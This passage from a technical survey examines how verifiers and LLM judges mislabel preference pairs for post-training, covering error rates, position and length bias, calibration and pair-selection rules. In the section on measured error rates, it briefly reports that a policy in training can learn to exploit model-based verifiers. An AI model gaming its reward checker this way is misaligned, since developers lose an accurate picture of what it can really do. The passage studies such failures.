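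The counts in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that mistaken rejections cluster on particular prompts. *TinyV* sampled four responses to each problem in a large mathematics collection and found that 87,000 of 226,000 rejections were mistaken. If every rejection had the same 38.5 per cent chance of being a mistake, at least 60 per cent of the prompts with a rejection would include a mistaken one. The actual share was 42 per cent. Difficulty confounds this comparison too, because a larger share of rejections is mistaken on easy prompts.

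When the checker's errors cluster on certain prompts, they can ruin the pairs from those prompts while leaving the totals almost unchanged. Suppose the 10 per cent f− comes entirely from a tenth of the prompts, on which the checker rejects every right answer. Every chosen response from those prompts is then wrong. With p at 0.2 and f+ at 0.05, about 79 per cent of their pairs have two wrong answers and 21 per cent are inverted. Over the whole dataset, at N = 8, the inverted share rises only from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, because most of the affected prompts yield no pair. If the false positives are concentrated instead, with f+ at 0.5 on a tenth of the prompts, 66 per cent of the pairs from those prompts have two wrong answers and 3 per cent are inverted.

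A wrong answer key is worse because it causes both kinds of error. If the key for the baker's problem said 28, the verifier would accept response 2 and reject any answer of 18, so every pair from the prompt would be inverted. *Checking the Checkers* reports faults in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a small set of Python problems. Inverted pairs are therefore rare in the worked example only if the answer key is correct.

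### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common checkers on 8,000 responses from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. The checkers had precision above 99 per cent, so nearly all the answers they accepted were right. Average recall, the share of right answers they accepted (1 − f−), was 86 per cent. It fell to 78 per cent on the hardest dataset and below 60 per cent on general science questions. Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models.

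High precision on a test set doesn't guarantee clean pairs on hard prompts. If half the responses are right, precision of 99 per cent and recall of 86 per cent imply a false positive rate, f+, of about 0.9 per cent. If only 2 per cent of responses were right (p = 0.02), a third of the accepted answers would be wrong at the same error rates.

In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues found that 38.5 per cent of rejections were mistaken. They counted a rejected answer as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one error. The share of rejections that are mistaken is often much larger than f−, because its denominator is the rejected responses and not the right ones. The paper's counts, which cover about a million responses, suggest an f− of roughly 10 per cent or somewhat more. The two figures are compatible if the policy solved most of the problems,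 as in the worked example at p = 0.8. Differences in language, such as words in the answer or the key, were the most common cause of mistaken rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

Weak test suites err in the other direction and accept some wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent when Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold. But a program that fails a larger suite isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang trained a small coding model on MBPP and audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6 per cent were confirmed as wrong, with a 95 per cent interval from 36 to 61. For two other models, the figures were 45 and 63 per cent. Counting every disagreement between the suites as a false positive could therefore overstate f+ by about a factor of two.

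Model-written tests reintroduce false negatives. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit by Rajan (2026) in which 61.9 per cent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A model-based verifier is a language model that compares a response with the reference answer. It can recognise that "180 minutes" matches "3 hours" without a special rule, but it can also accept answers that don't match. The clearest comparison in *Checking the Checkers* comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested verifiers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Their model-based verifier had an f+ of 33.6 per cent and an f− of 16.2 per cent, while a rule checker had an f+ of 0 and an f− of 10.4 per cent. If those rates held on every prompt, random pairs would divide as follows.

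| Verifier | p | Right over wrong | Both wrong | Both right | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.2 | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Rule checker | 0.8 | 70.6% | 0% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 0.2 | 36.2% | 58.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Language model | 0.8 | 46.0% | 4.6% | 44.9% | 4.5% |

The tendency to accept isn't universal. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

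Huang and colleagues tested model-based verifiers only on answers that a rule checker had rejected, about 17 per cent of which were right. On these answers, a general-purpose 7B model had a precision of 84 per cent and accepted about half of the right ones. The most accurate specialised verifier had a precision of 90 per cent and accepted 86 per cent of the right ones. Using a small model only to recheck the rejected answers raised overall recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98 per cent. For preference pairs, this second check removes some right answers from the rejected pool but lets a few wrong ones into the accepted pool, which is worthwhile on easy prompts but riskier on hard ones. Huang and colleagues also found that a policy in training can learn to exploit some model-based verifiers, so an error rate measured on a fixed test set may not hold during training.

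### Verifier-labelled pairs in use

Zeng and colleagues built their code dataset almost entirely with models. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and invented about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then wrote one solution per question, and the team deleted every test that the solution failed. This filtering removes many bad tests, but if the solution is wrong, it can also remove good tests and keep bad ones that share its mistake. The final dataset had 87,000 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

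They sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and applied the 80 per cent threshold and 40-point gap. This yielded about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions, and the other questions yielded none. A 7B reward model fitted to the pairs then chose the best of 64 programs from each of several policies. The average benchmark score rose from 40.9 with greedy decoding to 49.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 55.2 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A perfect selector would have reached 72.3 and 78.9. The labels were good enough to make the reward model useful, but it missed many correct programs.

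Zhu and colleagues took their responses from the reinforcement-learning run of an 8B policy on 24,000 problems with verified tests. The programs varied widely in quality because the policy improved during the run. Each pair preferred a program that passed every test over one that failed at least one test, and they added pairs whose rejected program solved a different problem. When they used the resulting reward model to train new policies on the same problems, the 8B policy averaged 38.6 per cent on four benchmarks and the 14B policy averaged 43.4 per cent. Training directly on test verdicts gave 37.0 and 39.1 per cent, respectively.

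Zhu and colleagues also fitted a reward model to programs from a run on KodCode, a larger dataset with synthetic tests. Policies trained with this model scored lower on all three benchmarks in the comparison. The gap was largest on Codeforces problems, where they scored 11.6 per cent against 16.0. KodCode's weaker tests are a plausible reason, but the problems and programs also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label errors.

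*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) set an early pattern for building pairs from reasoning in ordinary prose. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, a correctness measure scores the final answers, and each pair ranks a higher-scoring solution above a lower-scoring one. Training adds a term to the DPO loss to raise the probability of the chosen solution, which DPO alone can lower. The updated policy then generates the solutions for the next round, which keeps the pairs on-policy.

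*LegalDrill* (2026) lists several successors that improve reasoning through repeated rounds of DPO, including 2025 work by Tu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. In some versions, a stronger teacher model helps produce the pairs. Lee and colleagues applied the same basic rule in a single round to produce the right-over-wrong pairs described in the previous section.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

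*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* assumes a verifier that checks the final answer but not the steps that led to it. Response 3 to the baker's problem can therefore become a chosen response despite its unsound reasoning. A developer who wants sound reasoning would count that as a false positive, so the same verifier has a higher f+ for that developer than for one who wants only correct answers.

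The share of accepted responses with bad reasoning depends on how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the policy reasons soundly on 20 per cent of its attempts, which always gives the right option, and guesses on the rest. Out of 100 responses, 20 are right through sound reasoning and 20 more are right by luck, so half of the accepted responses are guesses. If the policy reasons soundly on only 2 per cent of its attempts, about 92 per cent of the accepted responses are guesses. Lucky answers are much less likely when the answer is a long number or an algebraic expression, so a developer who wants sound reasoning can reduce the problem by removing the options and asking for the answer.

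Small slips cause the opposite error, as when the verifier rejects response 2 for a subtraction mistake. For the same developer, a pair that prefers response 3 to response 2 is inverted. Both errors come from checking only the answer, so a more accurate answer checker wouldn't remove either.

For code, the verifier tests the program itself, so a bad explanation beside a correct program matters less. A program that gets the tested cases right for the wrong reason will fail on other inputs, and more varied tests can expose it. A proof checker examines every step, but it works only on formal proofs. Checking the method in a solution written in ordinary prose requires a person or a model to read the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models that score individual steps reward surface form over logical validity.

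## Labels from judges and what calibration adds

Unlike a verifier, a judge can rank responses to prompts that have no answer key. Its verdict depends partly on how the developer asks for it.

### Four ways to rank N responses

With separate scoring, the judge scores one response per call, for example out of ten, so N responses take N calls. The scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but a coarse scale produces many ties. If responses 1, 3 and 4 about the rolls all get 8, the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

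In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses together and picks the better one. Comparing every pair of N responses takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, and the results can contain a cycle, which no ranking can fit. This can happen even when each choice is defensible. For example, a judge might prefer response 2 to response 4 because response 2 shows its working, response 4 to response 3 because the method in response 3 is wrong, and response 3 to response 2 because response 3 reaches the right number.

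*Joint Consistency* (2026) lists three ways to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Copeland's rule counts wins and losses, Elo updates ratings after each comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model fits scores to all the results at once. Suppose response 1 beats the other three, and each of those has one win and two losses. Copeland's rule and Bradley-Terry both tie those three. Elo may separate them, but only because its ratings depend on the order of the comparisons.

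A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 comparisons to find a winner. A preference pair also needs a loser, so the developer can run one knockout among the first-round winners and another, for last place, among the first-round losers. For an even N, this takes 3N/2 − 2 comparisons in total. The tournament skips most pairs, so it never reveals a cycle. With the cycle above, response 1 always wins, and the response it meets in the first round always finishes last. The draw decides which response the developer rejects, and only one of the three possible draws gives a pair whose rejected response is a wrong answer.

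Ranking all the responses in a single list takes the least compute. The judge sees all N responses in one prompt and writes out a ranking, which can't contain a cycle and has ties only if the instructions allow them. But eight responses can appear in the prompt in 40,320 orders, so a developer can test only a tiny fraction of them to see how order affects the ranking.

| Format | Calls | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
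|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate scores | N | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout for best and worst | 3N/2 − 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 120 |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the values in the last two rows. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a tournament of economics papers in which the judge reads each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the match counts as a tie if the two verdicts differ.

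Two developers of large open models now use judges in post-training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report that the judge for *Kimi K3* (2026) writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, its developers replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model, which uses a rubric to reason about a response. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek's developers say this gives robust scoring with few human annotations. But because the same weights answer and judge, a false belief can produce a wrong answer and then a favourable verdict on it. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that neither developer reports whether the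 judge's scores are calibrated.

### Order, length and style

Judges' preferences still sometimes depend on the order of the two responses. *CodeHOI* (2026) tested four current models as judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on 120 pairs of generated scenes of hands handling objects. Swapping the order changed 11.7 to 20.0 per cent of the preferences, depending on the judge.

A judge may favour long responses, which is the familiar case, or short ones. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) found that a judge of short Chinese essays chose the shorter one in 68 per cent of the pairs on which it gave the same verdict twice. This figure alone doesn't prove a bias, since the shorter essays may have been better, for instance because they were less repetitive. The standard for a preferred response also varies between datasets. In *JudgeProfile*,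 Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that verbosity went with the preferred response in one public dataset and with the rejected response in another. To establish a length bias, a developer needs pairs of known quality in which length varies independently of quality.

There is less evidence on whether judges favour their own style. *RealCADBench* (2026) used Kimi K2.6 to judge six systems that build engineering models. Kimi K2.6 ranked GPT-5.5 first in both runs and Kimi K3, from its own family, third in one and second in the other, so it showed no obvious bias towards that family. Six systems are too few to rule out a modest preference. When one policy writes both responses, a judge can't favour one because of which model wrote it, but it could still favour the one closer to its own phrasing.

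### Asking twice

Suppose that, without position bias, a judge's log-odds for response A over response B would be 0.5, a probability of 62 per cent, and that position bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge then gives A a probability of 82 per cent when A is first and 38 per cent when it is second. The corresponding log-odds, 1.5 and −0.5, average to 0.5, so the bias cancels. If the judge only names a winner, it picks A once and B once, and the developer can record a tie or drop the pair.

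Swapping the order of two responses has no effect on a judge's preference for length, because the same response is longer in both positions. A judge that always picks the longer response therefore passes the swap test. Swapping also has no effect on a preference for confident tone or neat formatting, or on a wrong belief about the subject.

How much the test improves the labels depends on why verdicts change. If 20 per cent of them flip and position bias explains every flip, discarding those pairs removes the problem. If the judge instead guesses at random on hard pairs, its two verdicts agree by chance on half of them. Another 20 per cent of the original pairs then stay in the dataset with random labels. These make up a quarter of the pairs kept, so about one kept label in eight is inverted. Asking the judge again in the same order distinguishes the two explanations, because a judge that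 is guessing often changes its verdict and one with a pure position bias doesn't.

### What calibration means

Let q be the judge's stated probability that response A is better than response B. The judge is calibrated if, for every value c that it states,

P(A is better | q = c) = c

Calibration requires, for example, that A be better in 80 per cent of all the pairs that get 0.8. It puts no condition on any single pair.

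*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but replaces objective truth with annotators' preferences. "A is better" means that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer A. A pair that splits annotators evenly should get a probability of 0.5, which gives the judge a sensible target on open-ended prompts.

Calibration is separate from accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. As an illustration, three hypothetical judges label the same 100 pairs, and each assigns one fixed probability to whichever response it picks.

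| Judge | Stated probability | Right choices | Same choice after a swap | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 70 | 84 | 68 |
| Q | 0.99 | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| R | 0.95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Judge P is calibrated but wrong on 30 pairs. Judge Q is the most accurate, but its stated confidence implies one error in 100 pairs and it makes ten. Judge R always picks the longer response, so it is perfectly consistent. It often agrees with people, who partly share its preference for length, but it is right on only 60 pairs. A fourth judge that gave a probability of 0.5 for every pair, with A and B in random order, would also be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would carry no information about which response is better.

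Real judges can also be consistent across runs yet disagree with other judges or with experts. In *RealCADBench*, two runs of the judge Doubao put the six systems in the same order, but that order had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with GPT-5.5's. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, compared a judge with a panel of experts on 190 items. They agreed on 78 per cent, with a kappa of 0.54 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Rerunning the judge changed kappa by only 0.004, so repeat runs would not have revealed the disagreement. Two individual experts had an average kappa of only 0.43 with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from the judge.

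Some disagreement between judges comes from how they weigh a response's attributes. Cao and colleagues had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Two judges chose the same overall winner 74.0 per cent of the time. Even when they chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, a figure that excludes two judges with a severe position bias. Fitting new weights to each dataset's reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Reweighting changes which response wins, so it addresses a different problem from calibration.

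### Scoring and rescaling probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability into a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is the squared error, (q − y)², where y is 1 if A is better and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

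The judge controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p. Setting q = p does not generally minimize expected absolute error. At p = 0.7, a judge that states 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but a judge that states 1 has an expected error of 0.30, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

The other common proper rule is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong choice made with probability 0.7 gives a loss of 1.2, and one made with probability 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6.

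Proper scores measure accuracy and calibration together. The average Brier scores of judges P, Q and R are 0.21, 0.098 and 0.36, so judge Q does best despite its exaggeration, and stating 0.90 would improve its score only to 0.090. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the pairs into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated and observed shares. Judge P has an ECE of 0 and judge Q has an ECE of 0.09, even though Q has the better Brier score, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between methods, because a predictor that always states the average also has an ECE of 0.

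A developer with a labelled set can correct the judge's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on the labelled pairs. For judge Q, a T of about 2.1 turns 0.99 into 0.90. Platt scaling fits two constants, a multiplier and a shift. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. If pairs marked 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are correct 55, 66 and 62 per cent of the time, it maps 0.6 to 0.55 and both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.64, assuming equal group sizes. Because isotonic regression is more flexible, it needs more labels to fit reliably.

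Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so the judge's choice stays the same and every inverted label stays inverted. But calibration lets the developer estimate how many labels are inverted. If a calibrated judge gives its choice a probability of 0.9 on 100 pairs and 0.6 on another 100, about 10 labels in the first group and 40 in the second are wrong. The developer can drop the second group or reduce its weight. The estimate holds only for pairs sampled in the same way as the labelled pairs used for calibration, and picking the best and worst of N responses changes how pairs are sampled.

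### Training a judge to state a probability

Li and colleagues trained the judge itself, using Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write a probability. They compared two ways of using about 50,000 annotations. In the first, each of 5,000 prompts had ten annotations, and fine-tuning taught the judge to write the share of votes for response B. In the second, each of 50,000 prompts had a single vote, and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge with one minus the Brier score. An answer without a readable probability received a reward of 0. A single vote doesn't show how divided the annotators are, but the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the judge's average reward is highest when it states the true share.

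The table gives results on 1,000 test prompts with ten annotations each. Agreement is with the majority vote.

| Judge | Method | Agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Raw token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Gemma | Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Gemma | Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
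| Qwen | Raw token probabilities | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Qwen | Temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning on vote shares | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

For Gemma, a single fitted constant gave a slightly lower calibration error than reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning still gave a better Brier score, because the trained judge was better at identifying which response the majority preferred. A developer who already trusts a judge's choices may therefore need only the constant.

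In these tests, the votes in both the training and the test data came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from human annotators. The gains therefore partly measure how well the judges learned to predict Gemini's votes. On another dataset, PandaLM, the trained Gemma judge matched human annotations 73.2 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4 and the other baselines.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested calibrated probabilities as a reward. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that answers a fixed question, such as whether a response's final answer is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders, averaged the two probabilities and applied Platt scaling. In offline tests, about 100 labels were enough to reach the best quality, but the reward used in training relied on 1,024, all from other models' responses. They then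 froze the judge and trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems without access to the answer key.

Training with the judge raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. Training on the answer key reached 76.9 per cent, while random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 on the policy's responses during training. When the researchers used the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities, calibrated with the same procedure, the ECE was 0.141.

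It is less clear how much of the gain comes from calibration. Part of one of the paper's six hypotheses was that the new reward would produce a better policy than the judge with ordinary token probabilities, and the researchers marked that hypothesis as only partly supported. They also work for the company that built the judge.

Calibrated scores for single responses let a developer estimate the chance that both answers in a preference pair are right or both are wrong. Suppose the judge gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of being right, and that its errors on them are independent. The developer marks the first as chosen. The pair is correctly ordered with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and inverted with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Both answers are right with probability 0.24 and both are wrong with probability 0.14, so the pair has a 38 per cent chance of being uninformative about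 correctness. A pairwise verdict of "90 per cent for the first" would not show this chance.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on long answers

A judge can be calibrated over a whole dataset but miscalibrated on part of it. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to its choice on each of 1,000 pairs and is right on 800. It is right on 602 of the 700 pairs with short responses, or 86 per cent, but on only 198 of the 300 pairs with long responses, or 66 per cent. Long responses make up 30 per cent of the data but account for 102 of the 200 inverted labels. Neither a cut-off on the stated probability nor temperature scaling can separate the groups, because every pair has the same probability.

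Agnihotri and Kapoor found a gap of this kind between ordinary and hard problems. Their judge had a low calibration error on the ordinary training problems, but on problems the policy mostly failed, it gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17 per cent were. Training on those hard problems alone raised MATH-500 accuracy by 1.9 points to 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for training on the answer key, a difference within the noise. If the judge overrates every response to a prompt equally, their order doesn't change, but the developer would still overestimate how many hard prompts have a right answer to put on the chosen side.

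Judge labels are probably also less reliable for technical answers. When two judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they agreed 91.5 per cent of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0 per cent on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2 per cent on which was more factually accurate.

The developer can address this by checking calibration separately for each kind of response and, where it fails, fitting a separate correction or including the feature in the rescaling formula. To do this, the developer has to identify the relevant feature first and have labels in every group. With 100 labelled long pairs, the margin of error around an accuracy of 66 per cent is about nine points either way, which is small enough to detect the gap in the example but not a gap of a few points.

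### Judges that share their mistakes

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. When all three agree, they are right 98.5 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but that the same misleading feature, such as a confident tone, fools all three on 15 per cent of the pairs, and they err independently on the rest. The majority is then right only 84.2 per cent of the time, and adding more judges with the same weakness cannot raise this above 85 per cent. Unanimity also becomes a poor guide, since unanimous verdicts are right only 82.5 per cent of the time.

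Judges from the same developer seem to agree more often in some cases, but not all. In *CodeHOI*, the two OpenAI judges agreed on 84.2 per cent of pairs, while every other combination of two judges agreed on between 67.5 and 70.8 per cent. The two Anthropic judges agreed with each other no more than with the OpenAI judges. High agreement doesn't prove that judges share mistakes. Two judges choosing between two options would also agree 84 per cent of the time if each were right 91 per cent of the time and they erred independently. Labelled pairs are needed to distinguish shared errors from independent ones.

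In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) asks whether a developer with many judges should keep only the best ones. Li weights each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy on labelled pairs, so a judge with 90 per cent accuracy gets 2.2 and one with 60 per cent gets 0.4. A judge that is right only 30 per cent of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts against the response it picks, and it is as informative as a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time. After adding up the weighted votes, Li rescales the resulting probability using the labelled half of each benchmark and measures log loss (lower is better) on the other half, over 100 random splits.

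| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log loss, top five | Log loss, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel did best on all four, although dropping weak judges improved plain accuracy. Li attributes this to weak judges disagreeing more on difficult pairs, which makes the calibrated model less certain. The differences are small in absolute terms. On RewardBench 2, the typical probability given to the right response rose from 98.7 to 99.4 per cent.

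The theory behind the weights assumes that judges err independently given the correct label. Five copies of one judge with 80 per cent accuracy would always vote together, and the formula would turn their five votes into a probability of 99.9 per cent. Rescaling on labelled pairs can correct that figure to 80 per cent, but it can't add the information that five different judges would have supplied. Li reports that the full panel kept its advantage after duplicate judges from the same family were removed, so closely related judges don't explain the whole result.

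Without labelled pairs, a developer can't learn the weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compared judges from four developers on 517 coding attempts. It recommends a panel as a safe default when nobody knows which judge suits the task, but found that knowing the best judge was more useful than using a panel.

### Two pipelines

UltraFeedback, a public dataset released in 2023, relied on separate scores. GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each response with an overall score out of ten. Later that year, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, browsed the highest-scoring responses and found some with a 10 beside a harshly negative critique. These responses were ranked first because the ranking used the score and not the critique.

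When a rule picks the top-scoring response, such an error can affect a larger share of prompts than of responses. If 1 per cent of responses wrongly had the maximum score, about 4 per cent of prompts would have at least one such response among their four, and it would always rank first or tie for first. Swapping the order of responses or adding judges wouldn't have caught the error, because it was in the recorded scores. Argilla instead ranked the responses by the average of their separate quality ratings, and the dataset's creators later corrected the overall scores.

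Qian's November 2026 study used pairwise verdicts to try to make a small Chinese model's essays sound less machine-written. The policy, a version of Qwen3-0.6B, wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts, giving 896 possible pairs. Qian kept 382 pairs whose essays differed in length by at most 100 characters and included at least one that was not degenerate. Two instances of the same judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, then read each pair in opposite orders. They agreed on 307 pairs, of which Qian used 240 for training and held out 67.

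Qian calls the judge calibrated because it first got 16 out of 16 right on a test of pairs with known answers. That test measures accuracy on selected pairs. The judge outputs no probabilities, so it can't be calibrated in the sense used here. A judge that was right 83 per cent of the time would also get all 16 right about one time in 20. Because both verdicts come from one model, agreement between them rules out little beyond order effects and some random variation.

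The first DPO run used 89 pairs. The trained policy won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original on held-out prompts, lost 2 and tied 4, and its repetition fell to zero. The run on all 240 pairs failed. The median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Qian traces this to the 68 per cent of pairs in which the judge had chosen the shorter essay. The limit of 100 characters had reduced the length differences, but the chosen essays still tended to be shorter. A stricter limit of 30 characters also gave short essays, perhaps because a more conversational style tends to be briefer.

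Qian then added a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the chosen essay. A strong version restored more of the length but lost the improvement in style. A weaker version kept the style and had a win rate of 0.771 against the original policy, counting a tie as half a win. The paper gives two different figures for this policy's median length, 156 and 213 characters, both below its starting median. The win rates may be inflated because GLM-5.3-Flash judged both the training pairs and the finished policies, so it would favor a policy that had learned its preferences.

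## How choosing the best and worst responses changes the error rate

When a judge or reward model scores each of the N responses separately, the developer can choose which two to pair. This choice changes the label error rate even with the same ranker.

### Selection rules

The simplest rule is to pick two of the N responses at random and mark the one with the higher score as chosen. A developer can also keep all pairs, which gives 10 pairs per prompt at N = 5 and 2,016 at N = 64. Best against worst pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Best against random pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the others. With any of these rules, the developer can also discard pairs whose score gap is below a set minimum.

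Keeping all pairs gives the same error rate as drawing random ones, but the errors are clustered. If the judge badly overrates one response out of 64, that response appears in 63 pairs and wins most of them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that teams with human annotators commonly label either one pair or all pairs per prompt, although generating more responses is cheap compared with labelling them.

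### When the judge's errors are normal

Suppose a judge gives each response a score of V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the judge's error. Assume that V and X are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

Suppose two responses differ in score by d. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average half of the gap is a real gap in quality. The actual quality gap is normal with mean d/2 and standard deviation 1. The label is correct if that gap is above zero, so

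P(correct | score gap d) = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. A pair with equal scores is a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives a correct label 69 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 gives 84 per cent, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent.

For a random pair, d has a standard deviation of 2, so d/2 is a standard normal value. Φ(|d|/2) is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and its average is 0.75, so a random pair is correct 75 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps only random pairs with a gap of at least 2, Φ(|d|/2) ranges from 0.84 to 1 and accuracy rises to 92 per cent, but this discards 68 per cent of the pairs.

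Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one reaches the same accuracy with five responses. The highest and lowest of five normal values lie 2.33 standard deviations apart on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the average score gap is 3.29, and a pair with that gap is labelled correctly with probability Φ(3.29/2), or 95 per cent. But the gap varies between prompts, and small gaps lower accuracy more than large gaps raise it, so the average accuracy is 92 per cent. With 64 responses, the average gap is 6.6 and 99.9 per cent of the labels are correct.

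Even here, selecting the highest-scoring response favours responses whose scores are inflated by error. The best of 64 scores 3.3 above the mean on average, and half of that lead is error. The preference label is usually still correct because the worst response scores, on average, just as far below the mean.

### When the judge's errors are rare and large

Suppose a judge scores 98 per cent of responses exactly right but, regardless of quality, adds a huge amount to the scores of 1 per cent and subtracts a huge amount from the scores of another 1 per cent. The sizes of these errors vary so widely that the largest one almost always decides the ranking. The mistaken scores of 10 in UltraFeedback were roughly this kind of error, and they put harshly criticised responses at the top.

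On random pairs, this judge gets 2 per cent of labels wrong, compared with 25 per cent for the first judge. It misrates at least one response in 4 per cent of pairs, and the labels on those pairs are wrong half the time. But among 64 responses, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47 per cent, and an overrated response then becomes the chosen one. In 22 per cent of prompts, the judge has misrated both the chosen and the rejected response.

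The table gives label error rates. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the second judge overrated the response it chose.

| N | Normal errors, best against random | Normal errors, best against worst | Rare large errors, best against worst | Chosen response overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 64 | 9% | 0.1% | 12% | 47% |
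| 400 | 5% | under 0.1% | 48% | 98% |

Increasing N makes the labels more accurate when a judge's errors are normally distributed, but when the errors are rare and large, it has no effect at first and then makes the labels much less accurate. A developer who measured both judges on random pairs would prefer the one with rare large errors, which would be the wrong choice for comparing the best and worst of 64 responses.

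A wide score gap indicates a reliable label when errors are normal. When errors are rare but large, the pairs with the widest gaps are the ones that contain errors. A high enough minimum gap would then keep only those pairs, and about half of their labels would be inverted.

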